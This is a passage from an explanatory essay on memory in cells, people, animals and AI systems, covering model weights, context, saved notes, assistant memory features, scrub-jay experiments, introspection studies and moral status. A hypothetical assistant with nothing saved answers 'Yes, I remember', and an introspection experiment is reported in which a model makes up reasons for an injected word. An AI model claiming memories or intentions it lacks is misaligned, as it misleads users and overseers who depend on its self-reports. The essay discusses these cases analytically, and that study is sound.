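Stimulus specificity helps to distinguish learning from fatigue, but it is a poor reason to apply findings about cells to human memory, because the immune system is also specific and works by different means. The spacing effect is a better reason where experiments identify the molecules behind it, as they have begun to do with ERK. Even then, these molecules may explain only part of the effect in humans. A student who meets a French word again after three days may recall the earlier lesson, which a kidney cell cannot do, and this recall may itself strengthen her memory.

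Shared molecules are the best reason to expect findings to carry over, but each finding still has to be tested separately. KN-93 impairs learning in both Stentor and animals, whereas drugs that block protein production have opposite effects in the two. The findings most likely to carry over concern how a neuron changes and how long the change lasts. They are much less likely to explain why someone recollects an event rather than just knowing about it. K.C. presumably had the same CREB, ERK and CaMKII in his surviving neurons as anyone else, yet he could not recollect a single event of his life.

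## How artificial systems keep information about their past, and what each definition says of them

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it, and writes a reply by doing this repeatedly. It contains no CREB or CaMKII, so shared molecules cannot justify applying findings about human memory to it. But engineers can read every number inside a model, so it is easier to find where an earlier event left a trace in a model than in a snail. An assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude combines a language model with other software. It can carry information forward in the model's weights, in the text of the current conversation, in notes that it re-reads later, and through further training.

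### Weights, context, notes and further training

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns input into a prediction. During training, a program repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts the weights to make the real text more likely. After training on many sentences about Hungary, the model can complete "The capital of Hungary is" without consulting any source. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in Large Language Models*, call this parametric memory and test for it by switching off search, tools and saved records. They also describe methods that change a single fact by altering weights in particular layers. This is some evidence that engineers can locate facts in the weights, although a series of such edits easily changes unrelated answers too.

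The model also uses the text of the current conversation. When a user sends a message, the software normally gives the model the whole conversation so far, up to a limit that engineers call the context window. Reading this text leaves the weights unchanged. Instead, the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each piece of the text. Before predicting the next piece, it computes another list, the query, and compares it with every key. It then averages the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query better. This step is called attention. In simplified form, the share that piece i receives is

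aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ),

where q is the query, kᵢ is the key of piece i, and q·kᵢ measures how well they match. If three pieces score 3, 1 and 0, they receive shares of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. So if the word "peanuts" in an old message scores 3 while the model is writing a shopping list, it will usually affect the list far more than the other two.

*Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) describes attention as a working memory that the model addresses by content. But Zhang and colleagues report that models use information from the middle of a very long text less well, even though the whole text is available to them.

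Notes and databases let information outlast a conversation. The software saves some text, later searches it for passages relevant to a new question, and adds them to the context before the model replies. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The model then uses the passages through attention, just as it uses the user's latest message.

Further training changes the weights of a model that is already in use. Training on a user's conversations could alter later replies even if the software saved no notes. Further training is the hardest of the four to inspect and reverse, because one change may be spread over many weights, whereas anyone can open a file of notes and delete a line.

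### What assistants did at the end of 2026

Anthropic's assistant Claude saves short files on separate topics while a user chats. According to the company's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, the user can read, edit or delete each file, and a correction affects every later conversation. Users on paid plans can also ask Claude to search their old conversations.

Claude does not save health topics by default. A user has to turn on a setting if she wants it to take, in Anthropic's example, a gluten allergy into account when suggesting recipes in later conversations. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* adds that deleting a conversation does not delete the notes that came from it. Claude may therefore have a fact about a user but no record of the conversation in which she mentioned it, and in this respect the note resembles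 semantic memory.

ChatGPT's memory has come to rely less on users asking it to save notes. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the memory feature began in April 2024 and at first depended on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember something. A year later the company added a background process, which it calls dreaming, to compile notes from many past conversations. The version that OpenAI released in June 2026 relies on this process and also revises notes as time passes, so it can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

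This revision shows that a system can represent an event as past without any evidence that it has a feeling of pastness. It also creates a problem for Martin and Deutscher's causal condition. Suppose the software changes the note only because July is over. If the user cancelled her trip, the note records something that never happened. Even if she went, the software changed the note because of the date, not because of anything she reported about the trip.

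Neither company's description of its memory feature involves changing the weights for each user. *The sleep framework* (Google Research, October 2026) describes language models as largely static once deployed and proposes a "sleep" phase to update their weights. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) describes two parts of the method. One trains slowly changing weights on knowledge that the model has only in its context. The other, called dreaming, trains the model on material it has generated itself, whereas OpenAI's dreaming revises a store of notes. Google's researchers report that their method improves how models take in new knowledge and learn one task after another.

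*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) explains that models tend to recite a fact newly trained into their weights more easily than they use it, and that later training can overwrite earlier learning, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. The researchers trained Qwen3 models on twenty facts in sequence and tested them on earlier facts after later ones. The higher likelihood a fact had gained in training sometimes remained after a model stopped using the fact, a trace similar to the one left by Ebbinghaus's forgotten syllables. Testing only a model's answers can therefore miss a trace that a test of its probabilities detects.

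### A peanut allergy, from Monday to Thursday

Suppose a woman tells an AI assistant on Monday that she is allergic to peanuts. On Thursday she asks it for a noodle recipe, then asks whether the recipe takes account of anything she has told it. As a control, another user who has never mentioned an allergy makes the same requests. Whether the two users get different responses depends on how the assistant works.

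- **Open conversation.** She returns to Monday's conversation, so her message is still in the context. The recipe contains no peanuts, and the assistant quotes her message as the reason.
- **Saved note.** She starts a new conversation. The software saved the words "allergic to peanuts" on Monday and adds them to the context on Thursday. The recipe contains no peanuts, and the assistant mentions the allergy.
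- **Changed weights.** The software saved no text, but further training on Monday's conversation changed the weights. The recipe contains no peanuts, and the assistant cannot give the reason.
- **Nothing saved.** Monday's conversation left no text and no change in the weights. When she asks whether the assistant remembers her allergy, it replies, "Yes, I remember."

| Set-up | Broad view | Intermediate view | Narrow view | Pluralist view |
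|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open conversation | Yes, if the conversation is part of the system, because Monday's message changes the recipe | Yes, because the system stores her words and retrieves them | Not shown, because a system can quote a message without reliving Monday | Yes for someone who wants a safe recipe or a record of what she said |
| Saved note | Yes, if the note is part of the system | Yes, because it retrieves a stored fact, though perhaps nothing about the conversation | Not shown, because having a fact is not reliving how one learned it | Yes for a safe recipe, no for a record of the conversation |
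| Changed weights | Yes, even for the model alone | Depends on whether the change has content about peanuts | Not shown, and the system cannot even state the fact | Yes for a safe recipe, no for someone who needs the reason |
| Nothing saved | No, because Monday left no trace | No, because there is nothing to retrieve | No, because nothing links the reply to Monday | No for any of these purposes |

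The assistant with changed weights resembles Claparède's patient, who withdrew her hand but could not say what the doctor had done. An experimenter can test whether the change has any content by making other requests. If the assistant avoids the word "peanuts" but recommends satay sauce, which usually contains them, training has probably only made one word less likely. If it also leaves out satay and groundnut oil, and warns the user about a restaurant dish, it is using information about peanuts in tasks the training did not cover. That would meet the test of flexible use and give supporters of the intermediate view a reason to say that the assistant remembers.

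Even then, the content might be about peanuts and not about her. If the company trained the weights that all its users share, the control user's recipes would also lose their peanuts, and nothing in the change would identify the woman with the allergy. An experimenter should also check recipes without nuts, because training can damage a model's cooking advice in general, just as poison can stop a cell from contracting in response to any stimulus. *Some Memories Must Fade* (2026) concerns memories about users in a model's parameters, so this set-up is not purely hypothetical, though a model that cannot give any reason is an extreme case. Models usually recite newly trained facts more easily than they use them.

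Supporters of the narrow view can be most certain that software does not remember Monday when it has saved nothing from that day. In the other set-ups, they can say only that nobody has shown that the system relives Monday. Klein requires both a feeling of remembering and a causal link to a real experience, so a system with no trace of Monday would not remember it even if it somehow had a vivid feeling of doing so. On all the views, therefore, a system's claim "I remember" can be false. A model trained on human writing can produce the phrase because people often use it when asked about the past. Whether such reports are ever evidence of experience is a separate question.

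A correct answer would not prove that the assistant has a trace of Monday either. Suppose it adds that the allergy is to peanuts. Suppose also, with invented figures, that an assistant with a trace names peanuts 95 per cent of the time, while one without names them 30 per cent of the time because peanut allergy is well known. If the two kinds of assistant are equally likely beforehand, the correct answer raises the chance of a trace to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.30), or 76 per cent. If she had mentioned an allergy that an assistant without a trace would guess only once in a thousand times, the chance would be over 99 per cent. As with the painter and his ladder, an unusual detail is much better evidence than a common one. With software, we can also look directly in the store.

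### The model, or the model with its store

Several verdicts in the table depend on what counts as the system. In the earlier formula r = f(x, s), the response r depends on a stimulus x and an internal state s. If the system is the model alone, s is its weights, which are the same on Thursday as on Monday, whether the woman keeps the conversation open or the software saves a note. Her message or the note is part of the input x. On the broad view, the model does not remember the allergy, because it would respond the same way to anyone who sent that text for the first time. If the system also includes the conversation and the notes, Monday's message has changed s, and the system remembers the allergy.

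Both descriptions fit the same facts, so part of the disagreement is verbal, but there are reasons to prefer one or the other. An assistant with a store is similar to Martin and Deutscher's creatures with the metal box. The software writes, finds and uses the notes as a normal part of a conversation, without the user doing anything. Ross and Favela would also count a store as external memory for any system that can read it.

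A critic can reply that a model reads the note without remembering its contents, as the student read the formulae on his palm. The critic can add Rupert's objection that a notebook lacks the effects psychologists find in human memory. New training can disturb what a model learned earlier, whereas editing one of Claude's files leaves the others unchanged. By Rupert's standard, changed weights are therefore a better candidate for something like human memory than a saved note, even though the note is more reliable.

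If the store counts as part of the system, some of its notes may record events the system took no part in. Claude's users can import memories from other companies' assistants. Suppose the woman told a different assistant about her allergy on Monday and imported its notes into Claude on Wednesday. On Thursday Claude can retrieve the fact, which is enough for remembering on the intermediate view. But nothing in Claude took part in Monday's conversation, so on Martin and Deutscher's conditions Claude cannot remember *that conversation*. It is in the same position as Kent, who learned about his own accident from Gray.

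The model can also change while the store stays the same. If an assistant relies on notes and the company replaces its model on Wednesday, the new model was not in use on Monday, but the assistant still has its notes. If anything remembers the allergy, it is therefore the assistant as a whole rather than the model. If the model is instead trained on Monday's conversation, it is more accurate to say that the model remembers, because the trace is in the weights and any copy of them will carry it.

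### A definition written for language models

Zhang and colleagues' definition avoids most of these questions. They define a language model's memory as a persistent state that training or use has written, that the system can later address (find and read again), and that stably influences its outputs. They distinguish parametric memory in the weights, contextual memory in the current text, external memory in documents that the software retrieves, and procedural or episodic memory, which keeps a record of events across conversations and replays it.

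Under these rules, the open conversation gives the assistant contextual memory, and a saved note gives it external memory, or episodic memory if the software also keeps a timeline of what happened. The changed weights are harder to classify. If "addressable" means only that the right prompt brings out the effect, avoiding peanuts counts as parametric memory. If it means that the system can recall a fact, avoiding peanuts does not count, because the model cannot state one.

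Their definition is stricter than the broad view, because a lasting change must be addressable, and looser than the intermediate view, because it does not require content or require the system itself to have encoded anything. It does not mention consciousness, so it is far from the narrow view. If a company adds a cookery book to the database that an assistant searches, the book becomes external memory as soon as passages from it reliably affect replies, even though the assistant neither wrote the book nor chose to save it.

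In another way the definition is strict, because Zhang and colleagues do not count a retriever or a cache as memory until what it returns affects the output. If the software saved the note about peanuts but never retrieved it, the note would not yet be memory. By Josselyn and colleagues' definition of an engram, a similar trace in an animal could count before the animal used it. The stricter rule suits engineers, who want to know whether a feature affects replies, but it makes forgetting hard to distinguish from failing to look in the right place.

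In *Learning to Remember*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) distinguish memory from a long context window and from mere retrieval. They say a memory system must decide what to store, when to update it and what to delete. By this definition, the open conversation is only a long context, although Zhang and colleagues call it memory. The two surveys agree about how the software works, so a pluralist would say they chose definitions for different purposes.

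### Tests of event memory

In 2024, Jitang Li and Jinzheng Li proposed a correspondence between language models and Tulving's theory of retrieval, and Ji-An and colleagues related certain attention patterns to a model of human recall in which remembering one item tends to bring back its neighbours. By 2026, Han and colleagues were using Tulving's categories only as vocabulary, and warned that the shared terms are not evidence that human and artificial memory are equivalent. Researchers have also turned to narrower questions, such as what a store of events enables a system to do.

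Boyle and Blomkvist, in *Elements of Episodic Memory*, review artificial agents whose designers borrowed ideas from episodic memory. One of them, SOAR, stores copies of its past states and retrieves them from a partial cue. In a computer game about tanks, SOAR learned to dodge missiles and move out of sight of enemies, which an agent without the store did not do reliably. The robot iCub combines information from different events. It needed to do this to build the tallest tower it could from blocks of various shapes, because it had seen each block with only one other.

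Other agents look up what they did in similar situations and repeat whatever earned the most reward. They can learn from a single success, which helps in a maze where rewards are rare. But they may settle on an early success and miss a better strategy, so slower learners sometimes overtake them. Boyle and Blomkvist think these agents give us reason to investigate whether human episodic memory evolved partly for fast learning in new places with few rewards. They present this as a hypothesis, since people may not work the way the agents do.

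They also warn that a store of events is rarely the only difference between the agents researchers compare. In one task, an agent had to fetch a key, spend time collecting small rewards, open a door to see a coloured square, collect more rewards, and finally press a button of the same colour. An agent that could go back and raise the value it had given to earlier actions did better than one with a similar memory that could not. The agent had to remember the key and also learn that picking it up had been worthwhile. The best test removes only the store from an agent, but researchers use such tests less often than comparisons with other agents.

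Boyle and Blomkvist call what these agents have "event memory". It brings together several details of a past event but may lack a sense that the event is past or that it happened to oneself. They object that AI researchers sometimes use "episodic memory" for any system with some features of episodic memory. Researchers who study animals often write "episodic-like", because they do not know whether a jay relives hiding its food. Using the stronger term only for machines may lead readers to think, wrongly, that the evidence for machines is better. Event memory meets the intermediate view's requirement, but using the term does not settle whether these agents meet the narrow view's.

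More recently, *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (Pink, Vo and colleagues, 2026) tested memory for the order of events in people and language models. The researchers tested 97 people who had recently read Agatha Christie's novel *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, and gave the whole novel to two versions of the language model Llama 3.1. People and models answered the same kind of question, which showed two 50-word passages and asked which came first. Both were close to guessing when the passages were near each other and did better when they were far apart. For the most distant pairs, both models were right at least 70 per cent of the time.

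People might work out the order of passages from the plot, since a murder comes before its solution. To test whether the models did this, Pink and colleagues shuffled the novel in blocks of four sentences. The models did about as well as before, so they could not have been relying mainly on the story. The researchers also found that a single attention head, one of the many units that carry out attention in parallel, retrieved a signal of where in the text a passage had appeared. Interfering with this head affected the models' judgements of order. The researchers did not test people on the shuffled novel, so the experiment does not show whether people can judge order without the plot.

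The similar pattern of errors is weak evidence that people and models use the same method, because almost any system that estimates positions with some error will confuse nearby passages more often than distant ones, whatever method it uses. For example, if each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 20,000 words (an invented figure), the difference between two estimates has a standard deviation of about 28,000 words. The system will then order passages 2,000 words apart correctly 53 per cent of the time, and passages 20,000 words apart 76 per cent of the time.

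The readers also answered without a copy of the text, up to 30 days after finishing the book, while the models had the whole novel in their context. Pink and colleagues acknowledge that attention has almost lossless access to that context. So when a model got the order wrong, it had failed to retrieve information that was still available, whereas a reader who got it wrong might have lost the information or never encoded it.

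The models store and retrieve information about order, which is enough for the intermediate view. This would also partly meet Tulving's 1972 definition, which concerned what happened, where and when. It does not meet his later definition, and neither did K.C.'s knowledge of such facts. A position in a text also gives only a limited sense of "when", because it records only the order in which the model received the words.

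### Do the weights store a text?

Whether weights store training data can also matter in court. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case that the German collecting society GEMA brought over song lyrics. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, reports that the court treated the memorisation of lyrics in the model as reproduction under copyright law, and held that the exception for text and data mining covered the preparation of the training data but not the training itself. The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court. A week earlier, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because the model did not store or reproduce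 them. Getty has since obtained permission to appeal. The courts applied different laws to different models, so both could be right. If a model produces a lyric word for word with no other source available, its weights must carry the information needed to do so, but a model can learn from photographs what a football match looks like without being able to reproduce any of them. It is therefore more useful to test whether a model stores a particular text or picture than to ask whether weights store training data in general.

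## Whether remembering is evidence of consciousness

An assistant that has saved the words "allergic to peanuts" can leave peanuts out of a recipe days later. A user who notices this may reason as follows:

1. The assistant remembers my allergy.
2. Remembering is a conscious experience.
3. Therefore, the assistant has conscious experiences.

The first premise is true on the intermediate view. Tulving believed the second, and *Beyond the episodic–semantic continuum* quotes his statement that one "cannot remember without awareness". But "remember" has a different meaning in each premise. In the subscripts borrowed from Chalmers, the saved note is evidence that the assistant remembers₂ the allergy, whereas Tulving was writing about remembering₃. If the user means remember₂ in both premises, the second implies that nothing can retrieve stored information unconsciously, which Tulving did not claim.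 If the user means remember₃ in both, the first implies that the assistant relives Monday's conversation, and the note is no evidence of that.

Another user, convinced that software feels nothing, makes the opposite mistake:

1. The assistant is not conscious.
2. Nothing can remember without being conscious.
3. Therefore, the assistant does not remember what I told it.
4. Therefore, it has kept nothing of what I told it.

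On the narrow view, her third step follows if the first is true. The fourth doesn't, because a system can keep a record without reliving anything. The immune system keeps cells that recognise the measles virus, though hardly anyone thinks it relives the disease. Her mistake could matter if, for example, she mentions an illness to an assistant that her family shares.

A better argument rests on similarity to human recall rather than on the word "remembering". When people recall an event in detail, they usually have some experience of doing so, so another system that recalls events in much the same way may have experiences too. The argument's strength depends on how similar the two kinds of recall are, and on whether the same performance is possible without feeling. Researchers have examined both questions most closely in animals.

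### The scrub jays

Scrub jays hide food and dig it up later. In *Episodic-like memory during cache recovery by scrub jays*, Clayton and Dickinson (1998) let them hide wax worms, their favourite food, on one side of a sand-filled tray and peanuts on the other. In each trial, the birds hid one food, hid the other 120 hours later, and searched the tray four hours after that. When the search began, the worms had been buried for either 4 or 124 hours, depending on which food the birds had hidden first.

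In earlier trials, one group of birds had learned that old worms rot. For a second group, the experimenters had always replaced old worms with fresh ones. For a third, they had taken the old worms away, as a thief might. In the tests, they removed all the food and put fresh sand in the tray so the birds could not find anything by sight or smell. Seventeen birds hid both foods in the tests. The table gives the percentage in each group that searched the worm side first.

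| What the birds had learned about old worms | Worms hidden 4 hours ago | Worms hidden 124 hours ago |
|---|---|---|
| They rot | 80% | 0% |
| They stay fresh | 100% | 100% |
| They disappear | 100% | 71% |

The birds in the first group changed sides when the worms were old, so they were not just preferring worms. A preference for the side they had used most recently would have sent them to the worms if these had been hidden for 4 hours and to the peanuts if the worms had been hidden for 124, whatever the birds had learned. The second group's behaviour rules out this explanation, and also the possibility that jays forget worms faster than peanuts. The birds in the first group seem to have used information about what they had hidden, where, and how long ago.

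The birds' memory matches Tulving's 1972 definition of episodic memory. By 1998 he had added autonoetic awareness, the feeling of re-experiencing one's own past, to the definition. Clayton and Dickinson wrote that this awareness has no obvious sign in non-linguistic behaviour. They therefore called the birds' memory "episodic-like", meaning that it has the content of episodic memory but may or may not involve the feeling.

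Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke (2025), in *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays*, repeated the experiment with two extra trays in which the birds had hidden nothing. Only four of the 11 jays completed both tests. After four hours, all four went first to the worm tray, which had a 1 in 256 chance of happening if each bird chose among the four trays at random. After 76 hours, when the worms should have rotted, only one of the four went first to the tray of pine nuts, no better than chance. Total searches shifted in the same direction as in 1998, but the change in preference was not statistically significant. The replication is good evidence that jays remember where they recently put worms, but weak evidence that they track how long ago they did so.

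A jay could produce even the original result without thinking back to hiding the food, just as a cook can know that the fish in the fridge has gone off without recalling the day he bought it. Hoerl and McCormack have suggested that animals similarly keep a picture of their surroundings that they update as time passes. Zentall (2025), in *Episodic memory in animals?*, points out that a person can know what happened in Philadelphia on 4 July 1776 without having been there, and can vividly recall meeting someone without knowing where or when. So knowing what, where and when is neither sufficient nor necessary for episodic memory.

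A simple machine could pass the jays' test. Suppose a robot has a list that reads "worms, left, noon on Monday; peanuts, right, noon on Saturday", and a rule that worms last two days. At four o'clock on Saturday it calculates that the worms are 124 hours old and goes right. If it had hidden the worms on Saturday, it would have gone left. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* requires that an animal retrieve what, where and when, join them in one representation, and be able to use them flexibly. The robot comes close to meeting these conditions if it can also use its list for other tasks, but there is no reason to think that it relives Monday.

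### Questions an animal does not expect

Zentall's alternative is to ask an animal about something it had no reason to memorise. If someone asks what you had for dinner yesterday, you probably think back to the meal, because you did not memorise the answer beforehand.

Zentall and his colleagues first taught pigeons to report whether they had just been fed. Pecking a red light earned a reward if they had, and pecking a green light earned one if they had not. Separately, the pigeons learned that pecking vertical lines brought food and pecking horizontal lines did not. The experimenters then showed the red and green lights without warning after a trial with the lines. The pigeons chose correctly more than 66 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. When the experimenters reversed the outcomes, so that horizontal lines brought food, the pigeons were right more than 80 per cent of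 the time. Zentall thinks the surprise made the outcome easier to remember.

But the question came immediately after the food, so the pigeon only had to retain what had just happened and apply a rule it had already learned. That is more like keeping something in mind than recalling it a day later.

Gentry and Buckner's *Transitional gradation and the distinction between episodic and semantic memory* describes an experiment with a longer delay. Apes saw someone hide a tool in one of two places, and then used it. Two weeks later, seven of nine went first to the right place. If all nine had guessed, at least seven would have succeeded about 9 per cent of the time, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive. In another experiment, owners waited for their dogs to do something spontaneously, such as jump on the sofa, and then told them to repeat it. After short delays, 70 per cent of the dogs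 succeeded, and performance fell as the delay increased.

Gentry and Buckner think people recall particular events better than animals do because phrases like "the dinner last Thursday" pick out one event among many similar ones. A dog has to rely on cues in its surroundings, most of which also fit other occasions. They conclude that human and animal recall differ in degree. If so, there may be no point on the scale where researchers could say that episodic memory begins, and with it the feeling of reliving an event.

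### Could any behaviour show felt recall?

Tulving based a test that needs no words on an Estonian story. A girl dreams of a party with chocolate pudding but cannot eat any because she has not brought a spoon, so the next night she takes one to bed. According to *Neuroscientist's Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory*, an animal passes if it prepares a tool in one place to use later in another, for a need that nothing around it suggests at the time. *Children's mental time travel into the future* reports that children pass versions of the test at about four. Scarf, Smith and Stuart (2014), in *A spoon full of studies helps the comparison go down*, judged great apes by the criteria used for children and concluded that some pass.

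The spoon test is better evidence of planning than of reliving. A girl who had read in her diary that the host provides no spoons could also pack one, without reliving the earlier party. Most three-year-olds fail the test, but nobody concludes that they feel nothing. Failure may also have causes unrelated to memory. Gibbons did badly in tests that required picking up a stick to reach food, until an experimenter put the objects at shoulder height. As Boyle and Brown explain in *Why might animals remember?* (2024), a gibbon's hands make it hard to pick things up from the ground.

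Boyle and Brown (2024), in *Episodic Memory in Animals*, set out the sceptic's argument that nobody can demonstrate episodic memory in an animal, because it requires a feeling of re-experiencing the event and nobody can demonstrate that feeling in an animal. They think one can reject either premise.

One can reject the claim that episodic memory requires a feeling of remembering, because Tulving gave conflicting accounts of the feeling and little evidence that it is required. Rejecting the claim makes it easier to show that jays have episodic memory, but finding such memory in jays would then no longer be evidence that they are conscious of their past, since the memory could occur without the feeling.

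Boyle disputes the second step, arguing that the feeling has parts that researchers can detect separately, such as representing a scene's layout and the order of events. The case of R.B. is a problem for this proposal, because he could describe scenes from his past in detail but did not feel that they were his own. Evidence that a jay represents the layout and order of an event might therefore not show that it has this feeling of ownership, the part Tulving cared about most.

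Boyle and Brown also reply that scientists need not rule out the possibility that animals behave as though conscious while feeling nothing. We cannot rule this out for other people either, and we still study their minds. This reply works against someone who demands certainty, but it is less effective against a sceptic who points to the robot with the list. We can easily build machines that find hidden food without any sign of experience, whereas we have no examples of people who talk and act normally without experience.

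So the case for jays has to rest on more than their behaviour. All vertebrates have a structure that corresponds to the human hippocampus. In chickadees, which also hide food, hippocampal activity shows a distinctive pattern when a bird hides an item and again shortly before it retrieves it, but not when it merely visits the place. Boyle and Brown say that this suggests memories of individual hiding events, though they want more philosophical discussion of that interpretation. *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* counts episodic memory as an indicator of consciousness, and considers the case for these birds at least as strong as that for rats and mice. This is a reasonable use of the evidence if an indicator makes consciousness more likely without proving it. The same behaviour is weaker evidence of consciousness in the robot, because the robot lacks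 the birds' other similarities to us.

### Machines that say they remember

Phillips, in *What has episodic memory got to do with space and time?*, argues that verbal reports should not define explicit memory, since that would exclude infants and animals from the start, and people often struggle to put their memories into words. Language models can produce such reports, but there is reason not to trust them. A model trained on human writing would probably say that it vividly remembers something whether or not it felt anything. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, so a model's statement that it remembers is almost no evidence about its experience.

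It would also be a mistake to conclude that a model cannot have inner states just because engineers trained it to predict text. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this the "redescription fallacy". The training goal shaped the model, but it does not fully describe what the trained model does. Researchers therefore need to test whether a model's reports depend on the states they describe.

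In 2025 Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan asked models to estimate their own temperature. This is a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. If two words have scores of 2 and 1, the model picks the first with probability

e^(2/T) / (e^(2/T) + e^(1/T)),

where T is the temperature. That is 88 per cent at a temperature of 0.5 and 62 per cent at 2, so a higher temperature produces more unexpected words. A model wrote a short text and then reasoned about whether its temperature had been high or low. It could judge a low setting correctly, and a high one with extra prompting, though its accuracy varied. Comsa and Shanahan regarded this as a modest form of introspection, since the setting had caused the features of the text from which the model drew its answer.

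Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, compares this to asking a woman whether she was anxious when she wrote a paragraph about elephants. If she rereads the paragraph, finds it muddled and answers yes, she may be right, but she has inferred her answer rather than introspected, and someone else could have inferred the same from the page. A person may also mistake nerves for hunger, but she does not notice hunger and then wonder whose it is. Zakharova holds that genuine introspection rules out mistakes about whose state it is, and that the model's method allows them because the text could have come from another system.

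She suggested testing whether models judge their own text better than other models' text. In 2025, Siyuan Song, Harvey Lederman, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald proposed that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same effort or less. In their temperature experiments, models that seemed to introspect under the looser definition did not meet this one.

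Another experiment from 2025 is harder to explain in this way. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic recorded the activity pattern a concept produces inside a Claude model, then added that pattern while the model was processing an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, the most capable models detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, and they almost never reported one when he had added nothing. The conversation never mentioned the concept, so a person who read only the text could not have named it.

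Lindsey also tested whether a model could consult its earlier states. He put an out-of-place word into the model's answer and asked whether it had meant to write that. The model usually said the word was an accident. When he also added the matching concept to the model's activity from before the word appeared, the model was more likely to say it had intended the word, and it sometimes made up a reason. Its answer therefore depended partly on a record of its own earlier processing. On the intermediate view, this could count as remembering an internal state, though the experiment also shows that such a memory can easily be false.

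Zakharova has two further objections that these results do not resolve. One is that a system can monitor itself without introspecting, as a smart thermostat does when it measures the temperature of each room, adjusts the heating and reports to the owner's phone. The definition of introspection that Comsa and Shanahan drew on requires a system to represent its current mental states in a way that can guide its behaviour. If the states of a heating system happened to match someone's mental states, she says, that person could "introspect" by reading the display. This is a good reason not to treat self-monitoring as proof of experience, though François Kammerer and Keith Frankish, who proposed the definition, intended it to be neutral on that question.

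Zakharova also objects that a language model has no lasting subject to do the introspecting. Different data centres may handle successive steps of a conversation, and the steps are connected by a text that the model rereads each time. Following Jonathan Birch, she holds that this is too little continuity for a persisting subject. The objection is stronger against claims that a model recalls its past feelings than against claims that it detects a present state. An amnesic patient can report a headache that she will soon forget. The patient may still have her character and older memories, which a model may lack in any comparable form, but she does not need them to notice that her head hurts. Zakharova allows that a subject might exist only for a moment, and offers her other two objections to people who think so.

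### How people group memory with other abilities

Researchers' caution about inferring feeling from memory partly matches what other people assume. In 2007 Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner published a survey in which more than 2,000 people compared pairs drawn from 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, a frog, a man in a persistent vegetative state, God and a sociable robot. Participants judged which of the two was more capable of, for example, feeling pain, planning or remembering.

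Their answers on 18 abilities fell into two groups. The first, which the researchers called experience, included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and consciousness. The second, which they called agency, included self-control, planning, communication, thought and memory. For example, participants credited God with a great deal of agency and little experience, and the baby with the reverse.

The survey only shows what people associated with memory. It took place long before most people had talked to a chatbot, and the researchers did not ask participants to distinguish between reliving an event and storing a fact. Still, if people think of memory as part of competence, they can say that a robot remembers without supposing that it feels anything. Participants' wish not to harm a character depended more on its experience, while their view of whether it deserved punishment depended more on its agency.

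### Memory and moral status

Boyle and Brown suggest that episodic memory may affect what is good or bad for an animal. An animal that can recollect could enjoy a past pleasure again or suffer from flashbacks, and its relationships might feel different to it. It might also be able to put a present pain in a wider context. Animals without recollection could therefore sometimes suffer more, because they lack the comfort a patient gets from recalling that yesterday's injection was soon over.

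Some philosophers claim that conscious recall makes a life belong to one person. John Locke wrote in the 1690s that as far as consciousness can be extended back to a past action, "so far reaches the identity of that person". Thomas Reid replied with the story of a general who remembers capturing an enemy flag as a young officer but has forgotten being flogged as a boy, though the officer remembered it. By Locke's rule, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, but the general is not the same person as the boy. Derek Parfit avoided this contradiction by letting overlapping chains of connections link a person to her past. He also counted lasting beliefs and desires as connections, so she need not recall her past to be linked to it.

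K.C. could not recollect any event, so by Locke's rule the life before his motorcycle accident would not be his. But he kept his knowledge of his family and many of his abilities, and his relatives had good reason to regard him as the same man.

Even if Locke were right about identity, a being without recollection could still have moral status. Claparède's patient presumably felt the pin, and the prick would have been bad for her even if she had forgotten it completely, because it hurt at the time. Boyle and Brown mention that the larger claim may imply that a painless death does not harm an animal without episodic memory. Anyone who accepts this for animals has to explain why it would not also apply to K.C., who found the same blankness when he thought about his future. A defender of the claim might answer that K.C. had attachments and preferences that his death would frustrate. But many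 animals seem to have those too, so the argument would no longer depend on episodic memory.

Unconscious memory can matter morally when the being that has it is conscious of other things. H.M., for example, felt uneasy about his parents after hospital visits that he seemed to have forgotten. A nurse who frightened an amnesic patient every morning might leave the patient anxious all day, and the patient's inability to say why would not excuse the nurse.

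If a system has no experiences, its memory cannot cause it distress or comfort. Deleting such an assistant's notes might upset a user who relied on them, but it would not hurt the assistant. Someone who thinks that moral status can also come from having and pursuing goals might disagree, because a system that keeps track of its plans for months can pursue goals that a forgetful one cannot. On that view, though, memory matters only because it helps the system pursue its goals. The immune system and the shape-memory alloy also have lasting traces, and few people would say that we owe them anything.
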